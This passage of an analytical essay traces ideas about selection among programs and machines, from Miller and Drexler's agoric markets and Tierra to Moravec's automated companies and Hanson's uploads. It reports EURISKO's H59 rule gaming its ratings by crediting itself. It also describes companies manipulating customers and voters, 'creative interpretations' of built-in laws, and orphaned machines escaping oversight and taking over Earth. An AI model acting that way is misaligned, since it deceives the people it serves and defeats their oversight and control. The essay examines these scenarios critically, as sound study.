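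| Human market | Firms, business practices | Innovators, entrepreneurs | Net worth | Property law, enforced afterwards | Productive and wary |
| Direct market | Programs | Human innovators, other programs | Net worth | Property that programs cannot violate | Productive and wary |

Miller and Drexler's main claim is that the rules largely determine which behaviour wins. If so, a designer who wants useful programs should work on the rules and leave the programs to evolve.

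### Suckers, con men and tit for tat

Axelrod's tournament is the simplest case. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play each other in matches of about 200 moves. The winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats whatever its opponent did last.

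Miller and Drexler simulated a population with three strategies, in which a higher score meant more descendants. Suckers always cooperate, con men always defect, and the rest play TIT FOR TAT. At first the con men multiplied, because over 200 moves a con man earns 1,000 points against a sucker, who gets nothing, while two suckers playing each other earn 600 each. But the con men's success reduced the number of suckers. Two con men playing each other earn only 200 points each, whereas two TIT FOR TAT players earn 600 each. A lone TIT FOR TAT player among con men does slightly worse than they do, scoring 199 points to their 200. If players meet at random, however, TIT FOR TAT players do better than con men once about one player in 400 uses TIT FOR TAT. In the simulation, TIT FOR TAT drove the con men to extinction.

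A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if no rival can invade a population where it is already common. In this game, the stable strategies are retaliatory and nice, meaning they never defect first. Some suckers can survive as well. By the same arithmetic, a few con men entering a population of suckers and TIT FOR TAT players become rarer as long as suckers make up less than about half of it. The other players' readiness to retaliate protects the suckers, and careful customers may protect careless ones in the same way.

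### Trade and predation

In nature, an animal can take food from another animal by force. The prey gains nothing from this, so prey evolve defenses and predators evolve ways around them. Miller and Drexler call the result "teeth and armor", counting a gazelle's legs as armor. These arms races use a lot of energy. Trees put much of their energy into wood because each must rise above its neighbours to reach the light. Plants that cooperated could instead cover the ground with low growth and store the energy as sugar or starch.

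In an ideal market, nobody can take anything without the owner's consent. A participant that needs something must offer the owner something the owner would rather have, so both sides have a reason to make the exchange happen. This is why sellers advertise and open shops, while prey hide from predators. Firms in the same industry still compete, and one firm's gain may be another's loss, but they compete to be the better trading partner for everyone else. Living on gifts isn't a stable strategy, because participants that give their goods away lose resources to those that charge.

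The argument is about what connects one way of life with another. Grass feeds antelopes and antelopes feed lions involuntarily, whereas steelworks, car factories and dealers are linked by voluntary sales. If markets worked as nature does, Miller and Drexler write, people would steal their cars from dealers who had mounted an armed assault on the factories in Detroit. The argument allows for some cooperation in nature and some crime in markets.

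Miller and Drexler admit that they cannot prove the contrast, and their evidence for it is thin. They note that ecology textbooks diagram who eats whom, while economics textbooks diagram who trades with whom, and they take this to reflect what matters in each field. It may also reflect what each field set out to study. Their argument from the rules is stronger, but it covers only the two parties to a trade. A factory and its customers can both gain while its smoke harms other people. Miller and Drexler reply that computing has no equivalent of air, because a system can assign every unit of processor time and memory to an owner. That is true inside the computer, but the power station that supplies it can still pollute the air.

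### Direct and indirect markets

Miller and Drexler call the human economy an *indirect market*. In their view, it mostly evolves know-how, such as ways of organizing a factory or training salesmen. The profits from a good method go to the people who use it, and the method itself cannot spend money on spreading or even on being remembered. Rivals who imitate it may get it wrong. Alchian had noticed that faulty imitation sometimes produces something better, but Miller and Drexler stress that good practices spread slowly and inaccurately.

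In a *direct market*, whatever earns the money also multiplies. *Markets and Computation*, a companion paper by Miller and Drexler in the same 1988 volume, describes how this would work. Programs bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for the memory they occupy. A program that cannot pay its rent loses that memory. Programs charge the programs or people they serve, and whoever uses the final result pays all the costs along the way.

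Suppose somebody pays a translation program a dollar for a job. The program spends 50 cents on processor time and memory, spends 20 cents on the services of a dictionary program, and pays its author a 10-cent royalty. That leaves 20 cents, which it can put towards running a second copy of itself, perhaps with a small change. If customers prefer the changed version, it earns more and makes more copies.

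Moore's artificial plants copied themselves, but people took the harvest. In a direct market, a program copies itself and also keeps part of the surplus. By those two tests the process looks like replicator selection, and Miller and Drexler say that it resembles "social darwinism" more closely than the evolution of human societies does. They see no cruelty in this, because a program is not hurt when it goes broke. The process is still market selection, because as long as the rules hold, a program can obtain resources only by selling something a buyer wants.

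### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

Miller and Drexler based their case for money partly on what had gone wrong in EURISKO. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program worked with rules of thumb, such as a rule to try generalizing any operation that had often succeeded. Some rules created and revised other rules. Each rule had a numerical "Worth", on a scale up to about 1,000, which rose if the rule proved useful. According to Miller and Drexler, such ratings determined how much processing a rule received, so rules competed for high ratings.

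One of the first rules that EURISKO produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever another rule made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to devise because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

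Miller and Drexler regard H59 as a parasite, something that consumes resources and returns nothing of value. They consider Lenat's remedy too restrictive, because it would work fully only if every rule that rates other rules were frozen, which would prevent the ratings from ever improving. Forbidding rules to reward themselves would not be enough either. Two rules could reward each other, and a rule that another rule rated highly would gain by passing resources back to it, in effect paying a kickback.

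Miller and Drexler instead propose a currency that no program can create. A ring of programs that only pay one another must still pay for processor time, so it goes broke unless somebody outside the ring gives it money. Nobody has to understand what the programs do for this to work, much as an engineer can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining the gears.

A fixed supply of money would not have been enough to stop H59, however. H59 claimed a share of the credit for other rules' real discoveries, which is closer to forging a signature than to passing credit around in a circle. Preventing that requires records that only their owners can alter and an advance agreement on how to divide royalties. Miller and Drexler's design includes both, so it would probably have caught H59, though more through secure property than through conserved money.

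EURISKO also had successes, and they suggest when ratings can be trusted. Lenat used it to design fleets for Traveller, a spaceship war game, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. During the simulated battles, the program lowered the rating of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be invulnerable to them. That rating depended on whether shots got through armour, which a rule couldn't change by writing its name in a record.

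Lenat was also selecting among the rules himself, much as a breeder would. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that he left the program running overnight and returned in the morning to encourage promising ideas and weed out mistakes. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament win. H59 is one striking case from a system he supervised daily, and it doesn't show how often such rules arise. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page documenting the search for the lost code, enthusiasts found it in a Stanford archive after his death. One of them has got EURISKO running again, so it may now be possible to find out how often such rules arise.

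### Where customers enter

If money cannot come from inside a ring of programs, someone outside has to supply it, and Miller and Drexler give that job to people. In a closed system, the fees for processor time collect in one place, and whoever decides how to pay them out decides what the programs will evolve to do. In an open system that uses real dollars, human users would be "the ultimate source and drain" for the money. They would pay only for final results, and programs could choose which other programs to invest in along the way, so the system would not need Lenat's frozen judges.

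The rules don't require the outsider to be human, though. *Markets and Computation* mentions that programs might one day lease space for new computers and buy the computers as an investment. It also suggests that programs able to judge success could hire people to solve problems that need human knowledge. Miller and Drexler treat both possibilities as conveniences. Together, the two describe an economy in which programs own the machines, buy mainly from other programs and employ people.

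Such an economy could obey every rule of the ideal market, with no theft and with every trade leaving both parties better off in their own estimation. The programs would still evolve to serve whoever had money to spend, and that might no longer be people. If programs owned 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while people's grew by 5%, programs would own more than half after 35 years. People would be richer too, but programs that served only other programs would have the larger market.

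Miller and Drexler expected consumer choice to make the system serve human purposes. Their argument supports this only while most consumers are human or act for humans. Secure property rights stop others from taking what people have, but they don't oblige anyone to keep selling people what they need at a price they can afford.

### Tierra

Three years later, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), the biologist Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware described in detail Tierra (Spanish for Earth), a world of programs with no money and no customers. The only thing a program in Tierra has to do is copy itself. Ray wanted to study evolution, and he thought that selection by criteria fixed in advance could "never be as creative as natural selection".

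The programs occupied a block of memory that Ray called the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. The system gave each program a little processor time in turn. When the soup was nearly full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, though those that made many errors went sooner. Random changes to the soup and errors in copying supplied the variation. Most changes to an ordinary program break it, so Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions in which programs could survive more changes. A program in this language finds a piece of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using the code's exact address.

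Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, himself in 80 instructions. It located the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, obtained a free block of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The new copy then got its own processor time. Ray put a single ancestor into the soup, and its descendants filled the available space when they numbered about 375.

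Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind could arise from a single altered bit, which made a program treat the middle of its code as the end. It measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a 45-instruction offspring that lacked the copying routine. This offspring could not reproduce on its own. But Tierra only prevented programs from overwriting each other's memory, so they could still run their neighbours' code. The short program searched for the pattern that marks the copying routine, found it in a nearby host and used that host's routine. The host was not damaged, but it now had a competitor with little more than half as much code to copy. When parasites became too common, many had no host within reach and died out, and the hosts then recovered.

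Some later programs, 79 instructions long, resisted the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite got round the resistance. Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites, which took over the processor of any parasite that ran their copying routine and made it copy them instead. This drove the parasites to extinction. Among the hyper-parasites' descendants were 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Then a 27-instruction cheater occupied the space between neighbours and took control as it passed. The smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger*.

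Miller and Drexler had more or less described the conditions for this in advance. *Markets and Computation* criticized computers that give programs turns on the processor, because any program could get more processor time by starting more programs. Likewise, they were wary of giving programs votes, because the system would fill up with programs whose only function was to vote. Tierra gave its programs turns, so a lineage gained processor time by multiplying. It also protected property only in part. If programs had needed permission to run each other's code, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced.

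Full protection would not have made the remaining programs useful to anyone. A 79-instruction program that used its own code and took nothing from its neighbours still did nothing but copy itself. Secure property can keep programs from exploiting one another, but without buyers, nothing rewards them for doing other work.

Ray did not see the parasites as a failure. He started one run with 20 sizes of self-copying program and no mutation, and only eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite and let it go slightly longer, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Miller and Drexler had said that biology might be an excellent model for someone who wanted beauty and complexity, but they wanted programs that solve people's problems.

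This was replicator selection, but the programs were not feral. Ray controlled the size of the soup and the rate of mutation, and he could allocate processor time to favour large or small programs. He kept them inside a simulated computer, and the real computer handled them only as data. He warned that programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

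### Theft and fraud

Ray's precaution points to the assumption on which Miller and Drexler's argument most depends, that the system can make theft impossible. Human law mostly punishes theft after it has happened, but in a direct market, they wrote, programs "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light". The method is *encapsulation*, which means no program can read or alter another's contents, or use its resources, except through channels the other allows. Cryptography would protect the currency and prevent programs from posing as one another.

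*Markets and Computation* concedes that these protections are only as secure as the layer beneath them. A secure language keeps the programs written in it from interfering with each other, but a program running underneath it is not bound by its rules, so the hardware must also resist tampering. Miller and Drexler suggested keeping valuable programs on a few guarded machines and selling only their services. They also proposed an "opaque box", a computer with sensors that would erase its secret key if anyone tried to open it. A large system made up of parts on many machines, each protected by its own maker, would be harder to steal, just as a railway is harder to steal than a car.

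These measures are sensible, but they only make theft difficult, and the argument depends on theft being impossible. Selection would favour any program that found a gap in the protection, just as it favoured the Tierran programs that could run a neighbour's code. A direct market with such gaps would contain some parasites, and keeping it secure would involve an arms race of the kind that Miller and Drexler attributed to nature.

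Miller and Drexler did not claim that any simple rule could prevent fraud, because a system that blocked every fraud would have to understand every promise one program could make to another and recognize when it had been broken. The only law they thought both necessary and practical was a ban on using another's trademark. Otherwise they relied on wary buyers, who check what they get, take their business elsewhere if it is bad and warn others, much as TIT FOR TAT responds to a defection. A new seller without a record could put down a deposit that it would lose if its work was bad.

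Since checking is expensive, Miller and Drexler expected some firms to specialize in it and sell the results. A tester would pose as an ordinary customer, as restaurant critics do, so that a seller would have to treat every customer well. They thought buyers should look for sellers with a good record instead of avoiding those with a bad one, because a cheat can easily take a new name.

Another researcher, Thomas Malone, had thought that programmers could build programs that don't take advantage of each other. Miller and Drexler answered that the programs would have many authors with motives to take advantage of each other, and that some programs might evolve with market success as the only constraint. Like Alchian, they held that selection acts on results regardless of anyone's intentions. They summed up the profit motive as an instruction to do what people will pay for, "but cheat customers,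 if your reputation won't catch up with you".

A seller's reputation suffers only if somebody eventually notices the fraud. A buyer can tell at once that a program has failed to sort a list, but it is much harder to tell whether advice about a rare disease was sound or whether a long piece of software has a hidden flaw, and testers may be no better at it than customers. *Markets and Computation* accordingly claims that reputation services would work when buyers can judge the correctness and quality of what they get. Where nobody can, a seller of convincing work has the same advantage over a seller of good work as H59 had over the rules that made the discoveries, and it may well have lower costs.

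## Moravec: human customers on Earth, Darwinian competition in space

Miller and Drexler counted on people to supply the money that programs would compete for. In *Mind Children*, also published in 1988, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to eventually manage without people. He spent the next decade working out how that might happen. Automated companies on Earth would stay in business by pleasing human customers, while some of their machines in space would end up with neither customers nor owners.

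### The race that DNA loses

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that robots would come to think and act as people do, and then build and improve themselves. They could carry on human culture "without us, and without the genes that built us". Human DNA would be "out of a job, having lost the evolutionary race".

Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that people pass on one inheritance through DNA and another through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He thought the cultural inheritance already held far more information, and that intelligent robots would let it continue without the biological one. In this scenario DNA loses to culture, but whether people also lose depends on which inheritance they identify with. Moravec called the robots children because he identified with culture.

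Moravec's references to jobs and to an evolutionary race leave unclear what would make some machines spread and others disappear. A job implies an employer, who could dismiss the robots too, while an evolutionary race implies natural selection. Moravec also borrowed Richard Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker and urged people to guide the watchmaker's hand, which would be closer to breeder selection.

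Moravec had been clearer as a graduate student. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he argued that evolutionary pressures act on societies and economies as surely as on organisms, and that those able to expand fastest eventually dominate. He expected machines to cost less than people to make and maintain, especially in space, where they could turn lunar material into more factories. The first space settlements would contain both people and machines, but the people would increasingly act as a "parasitic drag". Settlements with more machines per person would expand faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero.

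Suppose a settlement's machines could increase their own number by 20% a year if they did nothing else. One settlement spends half of its machines' output on its people, so it grows by 10% a year. Another spends a tenth on its people and grows by 18%. If the two start out equal, the second is 33 times as large as the first after fifty years, although no customer preferred it. This is replicator selection, with whole settlements as the replicators. The first settlement has still grown to 117 times its original size and could support 117 times as many people. The ratio that Moravec wrote about can therefore approach zero while the number of people rises, at least until the settlements run short of material or sunlight.

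### How consumers get their money back

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected four generations of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2040, with minds comparable to those of reptiles, mammals, primates and finally humans. Factories, warehouses and offices would buy them first, and households later. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 *Scientific American* article, he described how sales would drive the improvement. Robot vacuum cleaners would make enough money to attract competitors and investment. This would lead to robots with arms, which would find even more buyers.

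Moravec described this process in two ways that seem to conflict. In *Superhumanism*, an interview with the writer Charles Platt for *Wired* in 1995, he said that progress "is inflicted on people in the same way that natural evolution is". Soon afterwards he said that people would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot. Both can be true, since a household can safely refuse a robot but a factory with competitors, like Butler's mill owner, cannot.

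As robots took over more work, people could share what was left by working shorter hours, but eventually the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing. Moravec expected most people to move into services, until almost everyone worked "to amuse other humans" and robots ran the farms and factories. He then noticed that money in such an economy would stop circulating.

In an imaginary town of ten farm workers and ninety entertainers, everyone spends $10 a week on food. The farm takes in $1,000 and pays it all out in wages, $100 to each worker. Each worker spends $10 on food and $90 on shows, so the entertainers receive $900, just enough to buy their own food. Then robots replace the farm workers. The farm grows as much food as before but pays no wages, so none of its income goes to the entertainers. They can still perform for one another, but the money they spend on food never comes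 back to them. Cheaper food only makes their savings last longer. Moravec called this the choking of the "return channel". In what he admitted was a ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

The town has enough food but too few ways for people to acquire a claim on it. Moravec considered two. The first is ownership. If one resident owns the farm and collects the $1,000, he has $990 left after feeding himself, and the other 99 residents can live by entertaining him. Moravec compared this with feudal society, with robots as the serfs and capital in place of land. He doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with it. James Albus, who headed automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

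Moravec also suggested that governments could tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". In the town, a tax of $1,000 a week would give each of the hundred residents $10, so everyone could eat again. He liked the word "pension" because he thought of the arrangement as the long retirement of the human race.

The choice between these schemes also affects what machines become. With a single owner, 99 people and any robots they employ compete to satisfy one person's taste. With equal pensions, residents all have the same amount to spend and therefore equal influence over which products survive. Miller and Drexler had noted that whoever hands out the money in a closed system of programs decides what the programs evolve to do, and in Moravec's economy whoever writes the tax law has that power.

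### Companies with the law built in

The pensions would make everyone a customer, and Moravec expected "choosy human customers" to provide most of the income of automated companies. Tax would be their biggest expense. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so companies would have to keep inventing things, such as robotic playmates, personalized works of art and trips around the solar system. Only companies whose inventions interested somebody would survive. Corporations can own property and make contracts under existing law, but they have no right to life, so competitors may legally put them out of business.

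Customers would see only some of the machines, such as household robots, which would be consumer products styled and programmed to please. Very different robots would extract materials and do the engineering and research. Moravec thought physical constraints would shape these robots, with little influence from human whim. Customers would select them only indirectly, by buying from the company whose mines and laboratories worked best. Most of the machinery in this economy could therefore become strange and powerful without any buyer asking for it.

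People would also keep the vote, which Moravec saw no reason to extend to robots. He wanted voters to shape how companies made decisions, as well as punish those that broke the law. A company's powerful reasoning modules would make the plans, while much simpler modules would rate the possible outcomes as good or bad. Lawmakers would prescribe the contents of the simpler modules. Moravec had in mind an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, perhaps the whole of corporate law, including human rights. Voters would thus act as breeders, deciding which traits a company may have, and customers would choose among the companies that conformed.

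Moravec thought that such companies would have no desire to cheat, but that they might find "creative interpretations of the laws", so the laws would need a period of tuning. He seems to have regarded this as a problem of the early years, but competition is likely to prolong it. If one company saves money by reading a tax rule in an unusual way, it can cut its prices, and its rivals must find similar readings or lose customers. Convenient readings could spread this way without any company wanting to cheat.

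He also admitted that accidents, unintended interactions or human malice could produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". As a further safeguard, he proposed "police" clauses that would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or even by using force. He also proposed antitrust clauses that would limit collusion and split any company that grew too large into competing parts.

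These safeguards would probably work against a single rogue company surrounded by sound companies of similar strength. They would work much less well against a flaw in the shared law, because every company would have the same flaw and none would be fit to police the rest. The two safeguards also conflict, because companies that can act together against a rogue can also act together for other purposes, which antitrust law tries to prevent.

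Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it and predicted that writing the laws for these machines would occupy the best minds of the century.

### Customers, taxes and votes

Companies that obeyed every rule could also cause trouble. Moravec wrote that, to win customers, they would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with "subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". He saw this as the companies "just doing their job" rather than malfunctioning, and he proposed no remedy.

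Customers who can be steered are poor judges of what serves them. Some orchids look and smell so much like female bees that males carry their pollen without getting any nectar. The bees still determine which orchids set seed, but the orchids no longer have to feed them. Similarly, a company that could create the wants it satisfied would still depend on sales, so it would still be subject to market selection, but its sales would be weaker evidence that it had done anyone any good.

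The damage would extend to politics, because the customers are also the voters. A company that could make people want a new virtual reality could presumably also make them want a lower corporate tax. The built-in law might forbid this, but lawmakers would then have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation in terms that a superhuman reasoner could not reinterpret.

Competition for companies would also limit how much people could tax them. Moravec expected big cities and large countries to lose importance, and people to live in smaller groups that he called tribes. Companies would operate worldwide, while each tribe would set its own taxes and share out the proceeds. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and lose its income, and Moravec thought the tribes would learn "modesty of expectation". Companies without workers can move easily, and he noted that poor countries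 might attract them with lower taxes, since the companies would no longer need a trained population.

Competition among tribes could do more than keep taxes modest. Companies as a group need the taxes, because taxes give their customers money to spend. But a company that makes 1% of all sales gets back only about $1 in extra sales for every $100 of tax it pays, so it gains by moving wherever the rate is lower. Each tribe would rather have a little revenue than none. If tribes kept undercutting one another, pensions would shrink everywhere, and so would the companies' sales. A minimum tax that applied to every tribe would prevent this. Moravec mentioned votes on "pan-tribal matters", so he had some common authority in mind, but he left taxation to the tribes.

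That puts a heavy burden on the voters, whose main job in his view would be to protect their pensions. If a company misbehaved, they could fine, restrict or dissolve it, using "force purchased from other companies" if necessary. They could also intervene directly in its software. Using force depends on the loyalty of the other companies, while intervening in the software depends on people understanding a mind much more capable than their own, or trusting a machine that claims to understand it. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the same account, calls it essential to keep the automated companies cooperating.

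As evidence that robots could be made to enjoy serving people, Moravec cited the worker castes of social insects and mothers that sacrifice themselves. In both examples, animals help their relatives, and natural selection maintains this behavior because relatives share many of the same genes. Selection would not maintain a robot's devotion to people for that reason, so the law and customers would have to maintain it for as long as they had any power over the robot.

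### Orphans and emigrants

In Moravec's account, market selection pushes the machines into space, out of human reach. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would make heavy research expensive on Earth, but companies would need that research to stay ahead in Earth's markets. Space offers sunlight, raw materials and room for dangerous experiments. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would grow using local materials. The grown colony might then do nothing but send product designs to Earth and receive sales reports.

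Such a division builds its own machinery, but its parent company decides what it works on, and customers decide whether the parent survives. If the parent goes bankrupt, a factory on Earth runs out of money for power and parts, and stops. A division in space has its own sunlight and ore, so it can carry on without any income. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

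The more companies customers drive out of business on Earth, the more orphaned divisions there will be in space. A receiver would normally sell a valuable division to a competitor, and the built-in law could oblige the division to obey its new owner, so most orphans might be taken over. But if 1,000 companies each had a division in space, 1% of the companies failed each year, and nine in ten of the orphans were sold, one division a year would still be left without an owner. Moravec did not think the built-in law would restrain such a division for long. It would be far from people and taxes, so the law would rarely apply, and it would keep altering itself with no voters to direct the changes.

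The other inhabitants of his frontier are former humans. Moravec thought people could eventually replace every part of their bodies and brains with something better, and that anyone who did so might become dangerous, since corporate law would not bind them. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve themselves within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human, including their pension, their vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. They would get a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. Perhaps they could also leave behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

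Moravec called both groups Exes. Orphaned companies become Exes when the safeguards lapse, but former humans become Exes because the safeguards work as intended. Earth keeps its own population tame by sending away those most likely to grow powerful. The answers to the four questions about selection change when a company becomes an Ex:

| Question | Automated company on Earth | Ex in space |
|---|---|---|
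| Who makes the copies? | The company's machines | The Ex itself |
| Who chooses what to copy? | Managing programs, under pressure from customers and within limits set by voters | The Ex itself |
| What does the choice reward? | Sales to people | Holding and gaining matter, energy and useful knowledge |
| Who keeps the surplus? | Taxpayers' pensions take part of it, and owners or the company the rest | The Ex, unless a stronger neighbour takes it |

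### Redesign and the final arbiter

Moravec expected the Exes to form an ecology. Some would defend territory near the planets, others would leave for the stars, and parasites would evolve, many of them from parts of larger beings. An Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably "be eaten", meaning that another would reorganize its materials, energy and useful thoughts for its own use. People who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before leaving might routinely be eaten too. He compared them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like students meeting company recruiters.

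This sounds like replicator selection, but unlike animals, the Exes multiply less by reproducing than by rebuilding themselves, and they do it with foresight. A species can't switch to an iron skeleton, whereas engineers switched from stone to iron bridges and kept the arch. If an Ex can give itself any design, selection might seem to have no further effect.

Moravec answered that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" because foresight is limited. An Ex has to predict how it will fare among others at least as complicated as itself, and prototypes reveal only short-term problems. Some Exes will make large mistakes, or too many small ones, and perish. Alchian made the same argument about businessmen. Intelligence changes which variants appear and allows much larger steps between them, but it does not determine which ones last.

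Survival alone only sorts Exes, as it did Alchian's travellers. For evolution in Lewontin's sense, successful Exes also need descendants or imitators that resemble them, and an Ex that constantly rebuilds itself might soon have little in common with its earlier self. Moravec dealt with this by dividing each Ex into a design that changes often and a "constitution" of general principles that hardly changes. Large Exes would sometimes divide or found colonies, and one might adopt part of another's constitution. Constitutions would be both "the DNA and the moral code" of that world, and those that worked well would slowly become more common.

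The scheme meets the three conditions, but selection in it might be weak. A few enormous beings that live for a very long time and often merge would provide far fewer trials than a dish of bacteria, so luck would matter more. Moravec wrote of "the lucky few" who happened to choose well.

Moravec did not expect constant war among the Exes because, he told Platt, fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". Exes would trade inventions and skills, and since they could remember billions of others, a cheat would find it hard to get new partners. Much of their competition might therefore look like a market, but the customers would be other Exes, and no law would guarantee anyone's property. A reputation for fair dealing protects those who have something to trade. People living on pensions might have very little to offer, and an Ex might still want the Earth they lived on.

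This leaves Earth in a weak position, because companies there would have to spend part of their output on taxes and on amusing people, while Exes could put everything into growth. Earth is in the same position as the settlement that looks after its people. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the defenders would grow more slowly than their attackers. In 1995 he told Platt that machines in space would eventually want Earth for their own purposes and that he didn't think humanity would last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and thought the machines would be interested enough in their origins to re-create people in simulation.

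### *Robot* and the South American marsupials

Moravec's second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, keeps both stages. His synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones, "to whom the future belongs". He considered the machines humanity's descendants and thought that people should bow out once they could no longer contribute.

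In the 1993 version, shareholders could collect dividends indefinitely. But according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, people would own the automated companies only nominally, and in *Rise of the Robots* Moravec predicted companies without "any human employees or investors at all". A company with no investors pays no dividends and can spend the money on growth, so competition would favour companies that no one owned. People could then get a share of the companies' earnings only through tax.

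One comparison in the book became much better known than the rest of the account because Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Moravec recalled that South America was once cut off from North America and full of marsupials. When the isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. In "a completely free marketplace", Moravec wrote, superior robots would affect humans in the same way. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

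The comparison with mammals can illustrate the outcome but not the mechanism, because mammals had no marketplace. Placentals took the marsupials' food and territory, or ate them, whereas Moravec's robots outbid people and needn't take anything by force. Yet people in his example stop mattering as customers, because the industries buy what they need to expand. Replicator selection then favors whoever turns resources into more industry fastest, even though every transaction is a legal sale.

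Being outbid is fatal only to those who have nothing valuable to sell. A rise in land prices, for example, hurts tenants but enriches landowners. Moravec's conclusion therefore depends on people owning little of the matter, energy and space being bid for, or selling it too early and too cheaply. His marsupial example also has exceptions. Opossums survived after North and South America joined, and one species now lives as far north as Canada.

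Moravec did not claim that people already lived under these conditions. In his next paragraph, which Joy also quoted, he wrote that there was "probably some breathing room" because governments collect taxes, which could support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". The comparison therefore describes Earth without the first stage of his account. It also shows that the second stage does not require outer space, since selection by growth could take over on Earth if taxes and corporate law failed.

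Joy called the passage "a textbook dystopia". He had come to it after reading an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would be suicide. Joy condemned the man but saw some merit in the reasoning, and he thought Moravec's book supported it. The two fit together, since customers who can't do without a product have lost the power to refuse it. But Joy worried most about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because they could copy themselves, so that "one bot can become many". The outcome in the quoted passage doesn't depend on runaway copying, because companies that kept perfect control of their robots could still price people out of existence.

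Moravec replied to Joy at a symposium called *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because people can develop them on a small scale and without special materials. He added that companies have a strong incentive to keep developing them, since a company that slightly improves a process grows at another's expense. He recalled a slogan from the late 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing ground to Japan: "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". Like Butler's example of the mill owners, the slogan is good evidence about a single manufacturer, but governments can tax or restrict all the manufacturers in a market at once.

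Joy made a similar point in an interview with *Salon*, a passage of which T0Morrow (2000) posted to a mailing list in *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*. Joy said that people had designed the constitution and the economic system so they could choose a social safety net whether or not it maximized profit. T0Morrow objected that Joy misunderstood spontaneous orders, meaning arrangements such as markets that develop without a designer. Moravec's scheme of taxes and pensions was a safety net of the kind Joy wanted. Moravec thought it could work for some time but could not last, because it would bind only the companies that remained within reach of the voters.

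## Hanson and Bostrom: copied minds that earn wages

Moravec wanted people who had turned themselves into machines to leave the planet with a severance payment. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if they stayed and looked for work. By then Hanson had done AI research for nine years and had discussed related issues with Mark Miller. Moravec commented on an earlier draft of the paper. Hanson's machines want to live, need an income and can turn down a job, as people can, but a factory can produce another one, fully trained, as soon as somebody pays for it.

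### The contract lawyer and her copies

An *upload* is a model of a particular person's brain, running on a computer. Hanson supposed that scientists would learn how brain cells affect one another while knowing little about how the whole brain is organized. They could then take a brain apart, record every cell and connection, and run the model without understanding it, as programmers can move old software to a new type of computer without knowing how it works. He also supposed that writing an equally capable AI from scratch would be harder. AI has since advanced much faster than brain modelling, so uploads now look unlikely to come first. But the economics applies to any worker that can pay for its own copies, which could include today's software agents that hold money.

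In Hanson's main example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have her skills but not her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. If wages are high enough, the copy can even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its salary. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage has fallen to the lowest income she would accept for one.

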